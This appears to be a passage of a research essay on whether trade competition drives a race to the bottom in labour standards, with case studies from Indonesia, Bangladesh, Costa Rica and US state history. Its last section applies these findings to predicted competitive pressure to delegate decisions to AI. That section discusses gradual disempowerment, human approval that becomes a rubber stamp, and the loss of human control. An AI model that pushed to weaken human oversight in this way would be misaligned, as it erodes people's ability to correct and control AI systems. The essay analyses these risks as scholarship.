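None of these studies examines an exporter that loses orders to an exporter in another country. A Bangladeshi factory that loses American customers to Vietnam is in much the same position as an American plant that loses them to China. McManus and Schaur's reasoning suggests that the Bangladeshi factory would also neglect safety, but their data cannot confirm this for a poor country.

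### Anti-sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia

In the 1990s, campaigners in rich countries accused Nike, Reebok and Adidas of tolerating low pay and poor conditions at their Indonesian suppliers. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) found that the campaigns led to large wage increases at the targeted factories.

In an earlier article, *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (2005), Harrison and Scorse used the government's compulsory survey of manufacturers, which covered about 13,000 firms in 1990. They looked at foreign-owned and exporting plants that made textiles, clothing or shoes in the districts where the campaigns had concentrated. Between 1990 and 1996, real wages for unskilled workers rose 20 to 25 per cent more in these plants than in similar plants elsewhere in Indonesia. Skilled workers' wages did not respond, as one would expect if the campaigns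 helped only the lowest paid.

Labour made up about 4 per cent of the price of a $90 pair of shoes, or $3.60, so a 25 per cent raise would cost only 90 cents a pair. But the factory received much less than $90 a pair, and unless the brand paid more, the 90 cents had to come out of that smaller amount. Harrison and Scorse (2010) found that profits and investment fell and smaller plants became more likely to close, which suggests that factories bore some of the cost.

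They found no significant effect on employment. The average number of unskilled workers at foreign-owned textile, clothing and shoe plants rose from 738 to 1,127 over the period. Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, disputes this finding, arguing that the targeted firms differed from the comparison firms. After allowing for some of these differences, Makioka found that the campaigns reduced employment at multinationals. This criticism seems plausible because Nike's share of the world shoe market grew by almost half during the 1990s, and that growth could easily hide the fact that its suppliers would have created more jobs without the campaigns.

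The Indonesian government also came under pressure from American groups, which had asked Washington to withdraw the country's trade preferences, mainly because of restrictions on unions and strikes. The government eased a few of these restrictions but responded mainly by raising the minimum wage, which rose by almost 150 per cent in dollars between 1990 and 1996. Messerschmidt and Janz expected governments to do the opposite, granting collective rights and holding back on rules that raise costs. One reason for Indonesia's choice may be that a higher minimum wage helped to calm a growing number of strikes, while stronger unions could have organised more of them.

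The minimum wage did more harm than the campaigns. Harrison and Scorse estimate that it reduced employment growth by as much as 10 percentage points. Many firms also ignored it. In 1995, average pay for unskilled workers was above the minimum at about 70 per cent of foreign-owned firms, but at fewer than 40 per cent of domestic ones.

### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, European clothing companies set up the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement to inspect their suppliers and have hazards fixed. American companies formed the less binding Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The government also raised the minimum wage for garment workers.

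Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, estimated the combined effect of these changes from six rounds of the national labour force survey. They compared garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse, in districts with many export factories and in districts with few. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker above roughly four-fifths of the others. Wages rose by about 10 per cent.

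The improvement in conditions is more certain than the rise in pay. In their 2020 draft, Bossavie and colleagues compared garment workers with workers in a mix of other industries whose pay and conditions had followed a similar path before the collapse. Conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose at first, but by 2016 they were at least 20 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and hours had increased. The published study, which found a wage gain, probably makes a better comparison because it also uses differences between districts. The wage result still deserves some caution because it depends on the choice of comparison group.

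Some critics argue that the response to the disaster led to job losses. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that, because of the response, Bangladesh had 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 per cent fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. If 4 million people worked in the industry in 2017, that is a loss of about 1.6 million jobs.

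Bossavie and colleagues' draft reports no noticeable fall in total garment employment, so most of the estimated job losses would be jobs that the industry never created. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast garment employment in Bangladesh would have grown without the disaster. It had grown by an average of 15.5 per cent a year since the early 1980s, a rate no industry can sustain for long. The estimate also combines the effect of the safety agreements with that of the collapse itself, which might have frightened buyers away even without inspections. The fall in the number of factories is easier to believe, since many small ones could not meet the new requirements.

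The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised experiment on one of the new safety measures, a law passed in 2013 that required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. According to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*, she worked with the Alliance, whose 29 members included Walmart and Gap, and randomly chose which factories went through its six-month programme to enforce the law. Because the choice was random, the factories in the programme are unlikely to have been better managed to begin with.

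*Responsible Sourcing?* (Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues, 2022) summarises Boudreau's results as showing that enforcement by buyers improved factories' legal compliance and safety measures. Workers were not necessarily happier. Bossavie and colleagues cite an earlier version of Boudreau's paper, in which she argues that reforms can reduce job satisfaction if they raise expectations that the factory then fails to meet.

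The experiment shows that foreign buyers can enforce a law that the state enforces poorly. Before Rana Plaza, Bangladeshi inspectors announced their visits in advance. But the experiment tested a committee, which costs a factory little. Buyers may find it harder to enforce rules on overtime, because factories often need overtime to meet the buyers' deadlines.

### Supplier codes in Costa Rica

Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues asked who pays when multinationals impose labour standards on their suppliers. They identified 165 supplier codes that 135 multinationals introduced in Costa Rica, covering areas such as pay, hours, leave and safety. They then used tax and employment records from 2008 to 2019 to compare these multinationals' existing suppliers with firms that supplied other multinationals.

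The codes raised monthly earnings by 4.5 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers at the affected suppliers. Four years after a code's introduction, however, these suppliers had lost about 7 per cent of their sales and 6 per cent of their jobs. They also employed fewer low-wage workers relative to high-wage ones. A multinational might introduce a code just when its local suppliers are in trouble for other reasons, so the study also looked separately at codes decided at global headquarters.

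These comparisons leave out workers elsewhere in the economy, so Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues used a model to estimate the effects on them. When suppliers hire fewer people, more workers look for jobs at other firms, which pushes down wages there. Suppliers also raise their prices to Costa Rican customers. In the model, about 30 per cent of low-wage workers gain 8.1 per cent in real terms and the other 70 per cent lose 3.1 per cent. The country as a whole gains 0.2 per cent.

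The country gains only because foreigners pay part of the cost, as in Im and McLaren's model of working conditions. The estimates imply that the multinational pays about 80 cents more for every dollar that a code adds to a supplier's costs.

Costa Rica is a middle-income country, and the suppliers most affected were small service firms. The results may therefore not apply to a garment factory in Dhaka, where buyers can probably switch suppliers more easily. The results also depend on the model, particularly the losses for the majority of workers, which nobody observed directly.

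### Pressure from buyers' prices

The best case for a race to the bottom between factories concerns the prices buyers pay. The labour scholar Mark Anner studied garment exporters, including Bangladesh, and found that the prices paid to suppliers fell while violations of workers' rights increased. He argues that pressure from buyers helped cause the violations.

Price cuts by buyers could lead factories to lower labour standards. Suppose a factory gets $5 for a shirt. Materials cost $3, labour $1 and other expenses 75 cents, which leaves a profit of 25 cents. If the buyer cuts the price by 5 per cent, the profit disappears. If the factory can't reduce its other costs, it must cut its labour cost per shirt by a quarter to restore the profit. It can do this by raising production targets, requiring unpaid overtime or using a cheaper subcontractor. A factory that refuses the lower price may lose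 the order to one that accepts it, in the same city or in another country.

A race to the bottom can happen without any government changing its laws. Buyers who demand safer factories may also demand lower prices. Bossavie and colleagues describe this in a draft paper on Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza collapse. Factories paid for most of the repairs while buyers pressed them to charge less, and some factories responded by raising workers' production targets. They also cite an estimate that 54 per cent of Bangladeshi garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors, where experts think conditions are worse.

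However, prices and labour rights can decline together without one causing the other. Clothing prices also fall when cotton gets cheaper or factories become more efficient. Recorded violations may increase because more people are looking for them, as they were in Bangladesh after 2013. To show that the squeeze harms workers, a study would need to compare factories whose buyers cut prices with similar factories whose buyers did not.

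In *Does Compliance Pay?*, Distelhorst and Locke followed more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries to test a related prediction, that buyers favour factories with poor standards. Factories that began to comply with buyers' social standards instead received about 4 per cent more orders a year, with a margin of error from 1 to 7 per cent. Clothing factories accounted for most of the effect, perhaps because campaigners have targeted that industry for so long.

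The 4 per cent gain in orders from complying counts against the idea that buyers simply look for the worst conditions, but it is a small reward. A factory with $10 million in annual sales would gain $400,000 in orders. At a profit margin of 5 per cent, that would add $20,000 a year in profit, or somewhat more if the factory has idle machines. Many improvements cost more than that, so a factory might lose money by complying even though its buyers prefer compliant factories.

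The other studies support parts of Anner's argument. McManus and Schaur's results are the best evidence for the mechanism, since plants under pressure became more dangerous. In Indonesia, the fall in profits is consistent with brands leaving their suppliers to pay for much of the wage increase. The Costa Rican estimates are evidence against Anner's argument, because multinationals there paid most of the extra cost. Tanaka's results show that having foreign customers makes exporters in Myanmar better employers, but conditions at an exporter can deteriorate as buyers cut prices and still be better than at a domestic firm.

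Price pressure probably harms workers mainly in ways that auditors cannot easily see. A missing fire exit is easier to spot than a production target that is 10 per cent too high. This would explain why fire safety improved in Myanmar with no clear change in hours, and why conditions in Bangladesh improved while some factories demanded faster work. The evidence for this explanation is thin, and these studies use no data from after 2019, so they cannot show whether the pressure has grown since.

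### Exposed workers and government rules

These studies are better than national indices at showing how trade affects the workers exposed to it. But comparisons within a country cancel out anything that affects exposed and unexposed workers alike, including most changes in government policy.

Suppose a government stops inspecting factories to attract foreign buyers, and conditions in all of them worsen by 3 points. Buyers' audits then improve conditions in export factories by 2 points. A study comparing export factories with others would correctly find that the audits improved conditions by 2 points. It would not show that workers in the export factories were still 1 point worse off than before, or that competition for buyers was the reason.

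The governments of Indonesia and Bangladesh both raised the minimum wage under pressure, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. But competition may still have limited the increase. After Rana Plaza, Bangladeshi garment workers demanded a minimum of 9,500 taka a month (about $120), up from 3,000. Factory owners said such a large rise would make them less competitive, and the government settled on much less than the workers had asked for. This looks like regulatory chill, although surveys of workers or factories cannot confirm it.

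## Evidence from the first era of globalisation and from US states

Most research on the race to the bottom uses data from after 1985, but there is also evidence from two other settings. Between 1870 and 1914, trade was growing and the ILO did not yet exist. Within the United States, firms can move between states without facing tariffs, so a race should be easier to see there than between countries. Legal protection mostly rose in both settings, but competition delayed some reforms. These delays are better documented than any fall in standards, although Alabama did repeal a child labour law under a manufacturer's influence.

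### Trade and labour laws before 1914

Historians have usually explained the labour laws of this period by domestic politics. Huberman and Meissner (2010), in *Riding the Wave of Trade*, found that trade also helped to spread them. They compared pairs of countries year by year, so one observation might record whether Belgium, in 1890, adopted a rule that Germany already had. If countries are more likely to copy their main trading partners, trade probably helps laws to spread.

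Trade sped up the adoption of labour regulations in the industrial core of Europe but had little effect in the New World. Huberman and Meissner attribute the difference to what countries sold. European countries traded different varieties of similar goods with each other, while New World countries exported more standardised products. Access to a partner's market was an important incentive for a country to adopt the partner's rules. This incentive is presumably stronger for a firm that makes a particular kind of cloth for French customers, and would struggle to replace them, than for a wheat farmer, who can sell the same wheat elsewhere.

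This explanation fits Im and McLaren's model of working conditions, in which countries can maintain better standards when buyers cannot easily switch to other suppliers. It also resembles the California effect, except that the pressure came from trading partners that sold similar goods. In a race to the bottom, countries would try to undercut those partners.

The main objection is that countries that trade similar goods are usually alike in other ways. Belgium and Germany both had factories, growing labour movements and reformers who could read about each other's laws, so they might have passed similar laws at similar times even without trading. Wang's study of modern exporters has the same weakness. A study of when countries adopt laws also cannot show whether governments enforced them, so it would miss a race to the bottom in enforcement.

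### When states should compete

*Regulatory Races*, a review by Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), covers research on labour law, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. It sets two conditions for a race. Firms must move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments must design their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux conclude that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

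Much more often, they find, politics within each state or country produces a patchwork of rules. They compare this to Tiebout sorting, named after the economist Charles Tiebout, in which people choose among places that offer different combinations of taxes and services. Where rules do become more alike, it is usually because governments have deliberately coordinated them or copied each other.

The conditions are useful but arguably too strict. Manufacturers in one state can lose sales to those in another without anyone moving a factory, and legislators may respond to threats to move that firms never carry out. Some New England textile firms, for example, built mills in the South, but most stayed and lost business to companies that Southerners had founded. A study that counted only relocations would miss most of that competition.

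### Shorter hours in Massachusetts

Massachusetts limited working hours for women and minors in factories before its neighbours did. The limits often determined men's hours too, because men and women worked in the same mills. *History of Labor Legislation for Women in Three States* (Beyer 1932) describes the legislature's debates in detail.

| Law passed | Maximum hours a week | Years since the previous law |
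|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 60 | – |
| 1892 | 58 | 18 |
| 1908 | 56 | 16 |
| 1911 | 54 | 3 |
| 1919 | 48 | 8 |

In 1874, a Senate committee argued that Massachusetts should not wait for other states to protect their workers. But the new law punished only employers who broke it "wilfully", which made it practically unenforceable until the legislature removed the word in 1879. Textile manufacturers then complained so bitterly about competition that the legislature ordered a survey of six states. The state's bureau of labour statistics found that Massachusetts mills produced as much per worker in ten hours as mills elsewhere did in eleven or more, and paid wages at least as high.

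If shorter hours did not raise costs, the race-to-the-bottom argument is wrong in its first premise, that better labour standards make production more expensive. However, the bureau had supported the ten-hour law, so it was not neutral. Massachusetts mills may also have had better machines or more experienced workers, in which case they would have produced even more in eleven hours.

The unions used the survey to campaign in neighbouring states. Their leaders had concluded that they could not reduce hours much further in Massachusetts until the rest of New England caught up, so they spent most of the 1880s lobbying in the other New England states and in Congress. Rhode Island passed a ten-hour law in 1885, and by 1890 the 60-hour week was general in New England textiles. A serious campaign for shorter hours resumed in Massachusetts only after that.

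This is good evidence of regulatory chill. Employers had an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger from other states, but union leaders did not, and some of them also thought it unwise to act alone. The state also raised its standard after its rivals had raised theirs, which is the pattern that Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for in modern data and did not find.

By 1890, though, mill owners were arguing that Massachusetts could not sustain another reduction in hours because new rivals in the South had longer hours and lower freight costs for raw cotton. The House passed a 56-hour bill that year, but the Senate rejected it and blocked another attempt in 1891. Governor William Russell replied that England already limited such work to 56 hours, and that a state dependent on skilled workers should treat them well. The legislature compromised on 58 hours in 1892. A 56-hour bill failed in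 the Senate by two votes the following year.

The campaign for shorter hours faced obstacles besides competition. Mill owners in Lowell had threatened to cut wages by 10 per cent on the day a 54-hour law took effect. Since 54 hours is 10 per cent less than 60, this would have left hourly pay unchanged and made the workers bear the whole cost. Most Lowell workers decided they preferred the longer week. Beyer thinks that with their support, at least the 56-hour bill would probably have passed in 1892. The depression that began in 1893 weakened the campaign further.

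### The attempt to bring back longer hours

In January 1898, after a slump in cotton manufacturing, mills across the region cut wages by 7 to 15 per cent. Members of the Arkwright Club, the textile manufacturers' association, asked the legislature to repeal the 58-hour law and return to the limit in the other New England states. They blamed the law for six years of decline. Workers struck against the wage cuts and campaigned for a 54-hour week.

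The bureau of labour statistics investigated again and concluded that southern competition was not a serious threat. It blamed the slump on mills that had expanded too quickly and produced too much cloth. The bureau was too optimistic about the long run, since southern mills eventually took most of the industry, but it may have been right about 1898, when northern mills still had an advantage in finer cloth.

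Both the repeal and the workers' proposal failed. According to the Samuel Gompers Papers, an edition of the union leader's correspondence, 54-hour bills failed in 1897, 1898 and 1899. The legislature did not reduce hours again until 1908. Competition from the South probably helped to prevent further improvement for some years, but it did not reverse the previous one. After 1908 the legislature cut the week by another eight hours in eleven years, while the southern industry was still growing. The strength of competition alone cannot explain both the long delay and the rapid progress that followed.

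Poor enforcement could have cancelled some of these gains. Around 1890, the head of the state police said he had only once found enough evidence to convict a company since 1879. A newspaper in Fall River, a major textile town, reported that many mills ran 15 to 30 minutes over the limit nearly every day. Over a six-day week, that adds 1.5 to 3 hours, about as much as the 1892 law later removed. The newspaper blamed the police, who believed that the public did not care about the law. Competition may have encouraged mills to cheat, but there is no sign that the state relaxed enforcement to help them compete.

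Massachusetts employers and unions agreed for years that Congress should set the same working hours nationwide. Employers may have supported this partly as a respectable way to oppose a state law. Their support faded as Massachusetts investors bought into southern mills, since an owner with mills in both regions had less to gain from equal rules. By 1927 a leading trade journal was attacking a proposal for a national 48-hour week.

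### Alabama's repeal

Alabama is the clearest case of a state lowering a standard to attract a firm. In 1887 it passed a law that limited women and children to eight hours a day and banned factory work for children under fourteen, according to Anderson's *Child Labor Legislation in the South*. No other state in the region had gone as far. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, people considered the law weak and unenforceable, and the legislature exempted two counties in 1889.

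According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's entry *Dwight Manufacturing Company*, the treasurer of the Massachusetts textile firm visited Etowah County, Alabama, in 1894 to look for a site. The legislature repealed the law that winter. Anderson, who supported child labour laws, attributes the repeal to the company's influence. Dwight built its mill at Alabama City and employed 2,600 people there at its height in the late 1930s.

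Both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions seem to hold here, since Dwight expanded across state lines and Alabama's legislature changed its law to encourage it. It is less clear that the change brought Dwight to Alabama. The firm might have come anyway for cheap labour and nearby cotton, and the old law would have cost it little because nobody could enforce it. Alabama's southern rivals had also never adopted the protection it removed, so Alabama was not matching cuts they had made.

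The repeal still had lasting consequences. The repealed law had briefly been one of the strictest in the South. In 1901, reformers proposed a much weaker one, with a minimum age of ten for some children and twelve for the rest, and a 60-hour limit on the working week for those under sixteen, but even that bill died in committee.

Alabama went against the national trend. Between 1880 and 1920, most states introduced minimum working ages and compulsory schooling, and child labour fell dramatically (Russo and Feigenbaum, 2020). Some historians doubt the laws mattered, arguing that powerful employers would have blocked them if they had still wanted many child workers. Using complete census records, Russo and Feigenbaum found in *Regulating Child Labor* that the laws substantially reduced child labour. Competition between states therefore did not stop most of them from passing laws that worked,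 though it may have delayed some.

### From state laws to a federal minimum

Pressure on northern standards grew after the First World War. Time magazine reported that Massachusetts mills, which employed about 125,000 people, were struggling against competition from North Carolina. It listed the 48-hour week and a ban on women working after 6 p.m. among their difficulties. Koistinen's *Business and Regional Economic Decline* describes how manufacturers in New England's declining industries lobbied from the 1920s for cuts in taxes and social legislation, which they said would make the region competitive again. These campaigns show that employers wanted weaker standards, but they don't show that governments weakened them in response.

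Some producers wanted stricter standards instead. In 1930 the Cotton Textile Institute, the industry's national association, proposed that mills stop employing women and minors at night. Storrs (2011), in *Gender and the Development of the Regulatory State*, explains that the real aim was to discourage all night production, because too much cloth was driving down prices. The plan mainly targeted southern mills, which faced fewer unions and weaker state laws. This is a rare real example of Chau and Kanbur's model, in which a labour standard benefits producers by limiting output.

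Congress set national rules on wages, hours and child labour in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. States may set stricter rules, but federal law applies where theirs are weaker. This limits what a state can gain by undercutting its neighbours. If states have not raced to the bottom since then, that would therefore be weak evidence about what they would do without a federal minimum.

### Child labour laws since 2021

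The Economic Policy Institute's *child labor* tracker counted 19 states that had loosened their child labour laws between 2021 and 8 September 2026, five of them in 2026. It also counted 19 that had strengthened their laws since 2021. At least six states did both. Alabama and Arkansas, for example, removed requirements for work permits or age checks but raised penalties for violations.

The institute is a left-leaning think tank that campaigns for stronger labour laws, and its count includes both minor and major changes. For five of the 19 states, the institute lists only laws on work with alcohol, such as a lower age for serving it. Among the most significant changes, Iowa abolished work permits, extended working hours and relaxed limits on dangerous work in 2023, and West Virginia removed from state law its list of occupations too dangerous for minors in 2026.

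The balance has recently shifted towards weaker protection. The Economic Policy Institute's *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026* (2026) found that legislators had introduced bills to strengthen the rules in only three states that year, compared with 15 in 2025. Of the three, only Oregon had passed one.

Competition between states explains these changes poorly. Many of the bills' supporters represent restaurants, hotels, grocers and home builders, which mostly serve local customers. A restaurant in Des Moines cannot serve those customers from Illinois, and a rule that also applies to its local competitors gives it no advantage over them. Legislators have also justified such bills by pointing to a shortage of workers, whereas states in a race to the bottom weaken protection to attract employers.

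Most of Iowa's neighbours did not follow it in weakening child labour protections. Illinois and Minnesota strengthened their laws in 2024. Wisconsin's governor vetoed a bill to abolish work permits for children under 16, and bills to loosen the rules failed in Missouri and South Dakota. Only Nebraska later weakened a protection, by allowing a lower minimum wage for 14- and 15-year-olds, and it had earlier raised its penalties for child labour violations. This is only one group of states, but if competition were the main cause of weaker protections, one would expect neighbouring states to weaken theirs too.

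Party politics fits the pattern better. Republicans controlled the legislature in 15 of the 19 states that loosened their laws, counting Nebraska's officially non-partisan one. Without the five states that changed only their rules on alcohol, the figure is 12 of 14. Republicans controlled roughly three-fifths of all state legislatures in these years, so the difference is clear but not overwhelming. There were also exceptions. New Jersey and Washington loosened their rules under Democrats. Ohio's Republican governor vetoed longer hours for 14- and 15-year-olds in 2025, though a narrower version became law in 2026.

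Organised lobbying helps to explain why the bills look alike. The Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group, drafted bills in Arkansas, Florida and Missouri, and supported others in Iowa, Kentucky and Wisconsin. This resembles the imitation that Carruthers and Lamoreaux describe. A cross-state study could mistake a national campaign like this for a race to the bottom.

### State minimum wages

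Minimum wages have risen in some of the same states. Voters in Florida, Missouri and Nebraska, all of which usually elect Republicans, approved increases to $15 an hour. Florida's voters did so in 2020, when the federal minimum of $7.25 applied in neighbouring Georgia and Alabama. A higher minimum wage raises employers' costs, so states should be reluctant to introduce one alone if they are competing for employers.

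Legislators in all three states then tried to let employers pay some young workers less. Florida's bill would have allowed minors in work-based learning programmes to opt out of the state minimum wage, and Missouri's would have set a rate of $12.30 for minors. Both bills failed. Nebraska passed a law setting a rate of $13.50 for 14- and 15-year-olds, although it also raised the temporary training wage for other teenagers. Party alone does not explain why voters and legislators disagreed, because many of the voters who approved the increases must also have elected the legislators who tried to limit them. The disagreement was within each state, and its outcome did not depend on a neighbouring state cutting its minimum wage.

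## What the evidence implies for predicted races in AI delegation

Some AI researchers predict a race like the one critics of globalisation describe, in which firms and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their competitors do. The labour evidence gives some reason to doubt that competition alone would end human control, since many governments kept or raised labour protections while competing hard for trade. But this evidence is an uncertain guide to AI, because delegation could save firms far more than weaker labour standards did, often requires no change in the law, and could weaken the people most likely to resist it.

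### The prediction

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the prediction in detail. They argue that people could lose control in small steps, rather than in the sudden takeover that many accounts of AI catastrophe describe. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI that did the same work better and more cheaply would weaken both kinds of influence.

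Competition drives much of the delegation to AI. A firm that keeps people in charge of its investments and supply chains will be slower and more expensive than one that does not, so it will lose business. A state that keeps people in charge of administration and defence risks falling behind its rivals. A country could restrict delegation by law, but it would bear the losses alone while others continued to delegate. Delegation can therefore spread even if nobody wants it to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same argument about managers, whom firms would replace with AI "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority" but because refusing would put them at a disadvantage.

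Tom Davidson, in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that competition would be strong enough. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and truthful AI advisers could warn leaders about what was coming. Unless AI systems pursue goals that their owners do not share, Davidson thinks a small elite is more likely to gain power over everyone else than all humans are to lose power. He also argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if it reliably served people's interests. In that case, more delegation would not be a move towards the bottom.

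Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. Jedlička also argues that it largely leaves out organised resistance and assumes AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although countries have very different institutions.

### An untested comparison

The phrase "race to the bottom" is common in writing about AI. According to a summary of an interview by Robert Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, applies it to ordinary competition between firms. The research on labour standards is much less familiar in that writing. Kulveit and colleagues mention labour regulation only as a cost of employing people that firms avoid by using AI. Davidson does not discuss it, and Jedlička writes about unions and machine-breaking but not about whether countries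 competed to weaken labour law. The inferences below therefore come from neither side of the debate, and nobody has tested them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) does cite the labour research, but for a claim it does not support. The report lists the study by Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi among its evidence that firms tend to spend too little on safety in highly competitive markets where fixed costs are high and each extra sale costs little. That study examined countries' labour practices, not firms' spending on safety, and it found no race to the bottom. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) is more careful, noting that competition between regulators can also lead to more regulation.

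### What the labour findings would predict

Collective rights declined in many countries at once, but Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no sign that countries were following their closest export rivals. The use of AI could also rise everywhere because the systems get cheaper and better. If every accountancy firm buys the same software in the same year, that does not show that any of them did so because it feared competition from the others. A better test would compare firms whose close rivals had delegated a decision to AI with similar firms whose close rivals had not.

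The remedy depends on why firms delegate to AI, even if people lose control either way. An agreement between competitors helps most if each would prefer to keep people in charge and delegates only because the others do. If firms would delegate anyway, governments would need to restrict delegation even where nobody feels forced into it.

Davies and Vadlamannati, and later Wang, did report a race, but more in practices than in laws. The equivalent for AI would be a person who still signs off on decisions but no longer makes them. Suppose a bank requires an employee to approve every loan that its AI system recommends. An employee who handles 400 loans in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If faster rivals lead the bank to raise the number to 2,000, each loan gets about 14 seconds, yet the bank still follows its own rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in government,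 with politicians formally in charge but dependent on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

This inference is no stronger than the labour finding it relies on, which may partly reflect better reporting of violations. Human review of AI could also be easier to monitor than conditions in a garment factory, because software can record how long a reviewer spent on each case.

Messerschmidt and Janz found that larger investment inflows were associated with weaker labour protection only where the rules raised firms' costs. For AI, this suggests that a requirement for human approval of every decision would weaken before a requirement to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. However, the effects on labour law were tiny, and Indonesia went against this pattern in the 1990s, when it raised its minimum wage but conceded little to unions. A human check may also pay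 for itself by preventing expensive mistakes.

The competitive pressure on a firm or country should depend on how close its competitors are, as in Im and McLaren's model of working conditions. Delegation should therefore spread fastest where customers can easily switch between near-identical services, such as freight booking or online advertising. By contrast, a court or a primary school does not lose its users to a faster one abroad. Kulveit and colleagues think such institutions would still be at risk, because changes in one part of society put pressure on the others. For instance, a court might have to delegate if law firms used AI to file more cases than its judges could read.

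Few states lead in AI, and they are closely matched. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Davidson thinks so few parties could probably reach an agreement. Chau and Kanbur's model lends this view some support, since two large exporters of similar size can sustain high standards together if they are patient. But in the game-theory models that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews, the value of being first can weaken incentives for safety, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

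Finally, large buyers can sometimes raise standards, though Greenhill and colleagues found good evidence of this only for laws. A large market such as the EU could demand human control over the AI systems sold there. But customers couldn't tell from an insurance quote whether a person had checked it, just as they can't tell from clothing what conditions it was made under.

In one respect, buyers have a stronger reason to care about AI than about labour standards. A hospital that buys unreliable diagnostic software will suffer from its mistakes, whereas a shopper loses nothing when a garment worker is mistreated. But this gives the hospital a reason to demand accuracy, which would favour delegation if the software made fewer mistakes without a doctor in charge.

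### A saving ten times larger

In the earlier example, a limit on working hours added 10 cents to the cost of a $10 shirt. Now suppose that an exporting country's factories can save $1 a shirt by handing planning, purchasing and supervision to AI, and that they pass the whole saving on to buyers. The table shows how sales change with the 10-cent increase and the $1 saving, using the same elasticities as before (4 for a single exporter and 1 for shirts overall).

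| | Saving of 10 cents | Saving of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| One country makes the saving alone | +4 per cent | +52 per cent |
| Every country makes it | +1 per cent | +11 per cent |
| One country refuses while all the others make it | −3 per cent | −27 per cent |

A weak response to a small saving is a poor guide to the response to a large one, which is probably the best reason not to take comfort from the small effects in the labour research. Olney's estimates, for example, imply that two decades of looser dismissal rules raised American affiliates' sales in rich countries by only about 4 per cent. A government might accept a 3 per cent loss of sales to keep a protection that workers value, but few would accept a loss of 27 per cent.

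A joint agreement to refuse the saving would also be harder to justify. In the original example, exporters were better off if they all kept the limit, because it was worth more to workers than the jobs lost because of it. With the larger saving, exporters would all give up 11 per cent more sales, and their customers would give up cheaper shirts. Human control would have to be worth a great deal to make up for those losses.

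However, using AI and removing the people who check it are separate sources of savings. Suppose 90 cents of the $1 comes from letting AI do the work, and only the last 10 cents from dropping the manager who approves its decisions. Competition would then push factories hard to use AI, but it would push them no harder to drop the manager than to scrap the limit on hours. Much of the disagreement about delegation depends on how the saving divides between these two steps, and none of the works discussed here measures this split.

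The division could also change. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a point at which firms run by AI set the pace and others need still more AI just to keep up. The people who check decisions would then be the slowest part of the business. This seems likely in work such as financial trading, where nobody can approve thousands of trades a second, but not in work such as purchasing, where a manager can easily approve a monthly plan.

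*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how quickly such changes might happen. If firms combine people and machines, the human share of the work falls gradually as AI improves. But if each firm uses only people or only machines, a small improvement can eliminate all the human-only firms at once, as soon as machines become cheaper. The model covers who does the work, not who controls it, but it gives a reason not to assume that change will stay slow just because it has been slow so far.

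### Delegation without a change in law

A race to the bottom in labour standards usually requires governments to repeal a law or stop enforcing it. Firms can often delegate decisions to AI without either change, because most business decisions do not legally have to be made by a person. The finding that governments did not cut labour standards when their export rivals did is therefore only indirect evidence about what firms will do.

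The closest labour evidence is McManus and Schaur's finding that import competition made smaller American plants less safe, which required no change in safety law. Competition could similarly lead firms to delegate more to AI. Delegation could also spread because firms that refuse it fail. Unlike a country that loses clothing orders, a firm that loses its customers may close, so the share of firms run largely by AI could rise even if no manager changed their mind about delegating.

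*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another way competition could lead firms to automate too much. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales across the economy. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales. With ten equal firms, each might bear about a tenth. Every firm in the model therefore automates, even though all of them foresee the damage, and no voluntary agreement holds. A tax on automation equal to the loss each firm imposes on the others would solve the problem. The argument has the same structure as Necker's about Sunday work, with firms in place of countries. But the paper concerns lost jobs and spending, and firms could automate most jobs while people still made the important decisions.

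Firms also have reasons besides regulation to hold back. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that risky AI products could damage users' trust and a company's reputation. The labour evidence suggests that the rewards for caution are real but small. Distelhorst and Locke found that compliant factories received more orders, but the extra orders might not cover the cost of complying.

A practice that no law restricts today may still be restricted later. Many labour standards began this way, and employers could set hours and hire children as they wished until governments stopped them. Legislators who act late can still succeed, as Russo and Feigenbaum found for American child labour laws, provided that firms can still operate without the practice and somebody has the power to demand a change.

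### Who could resist delegation

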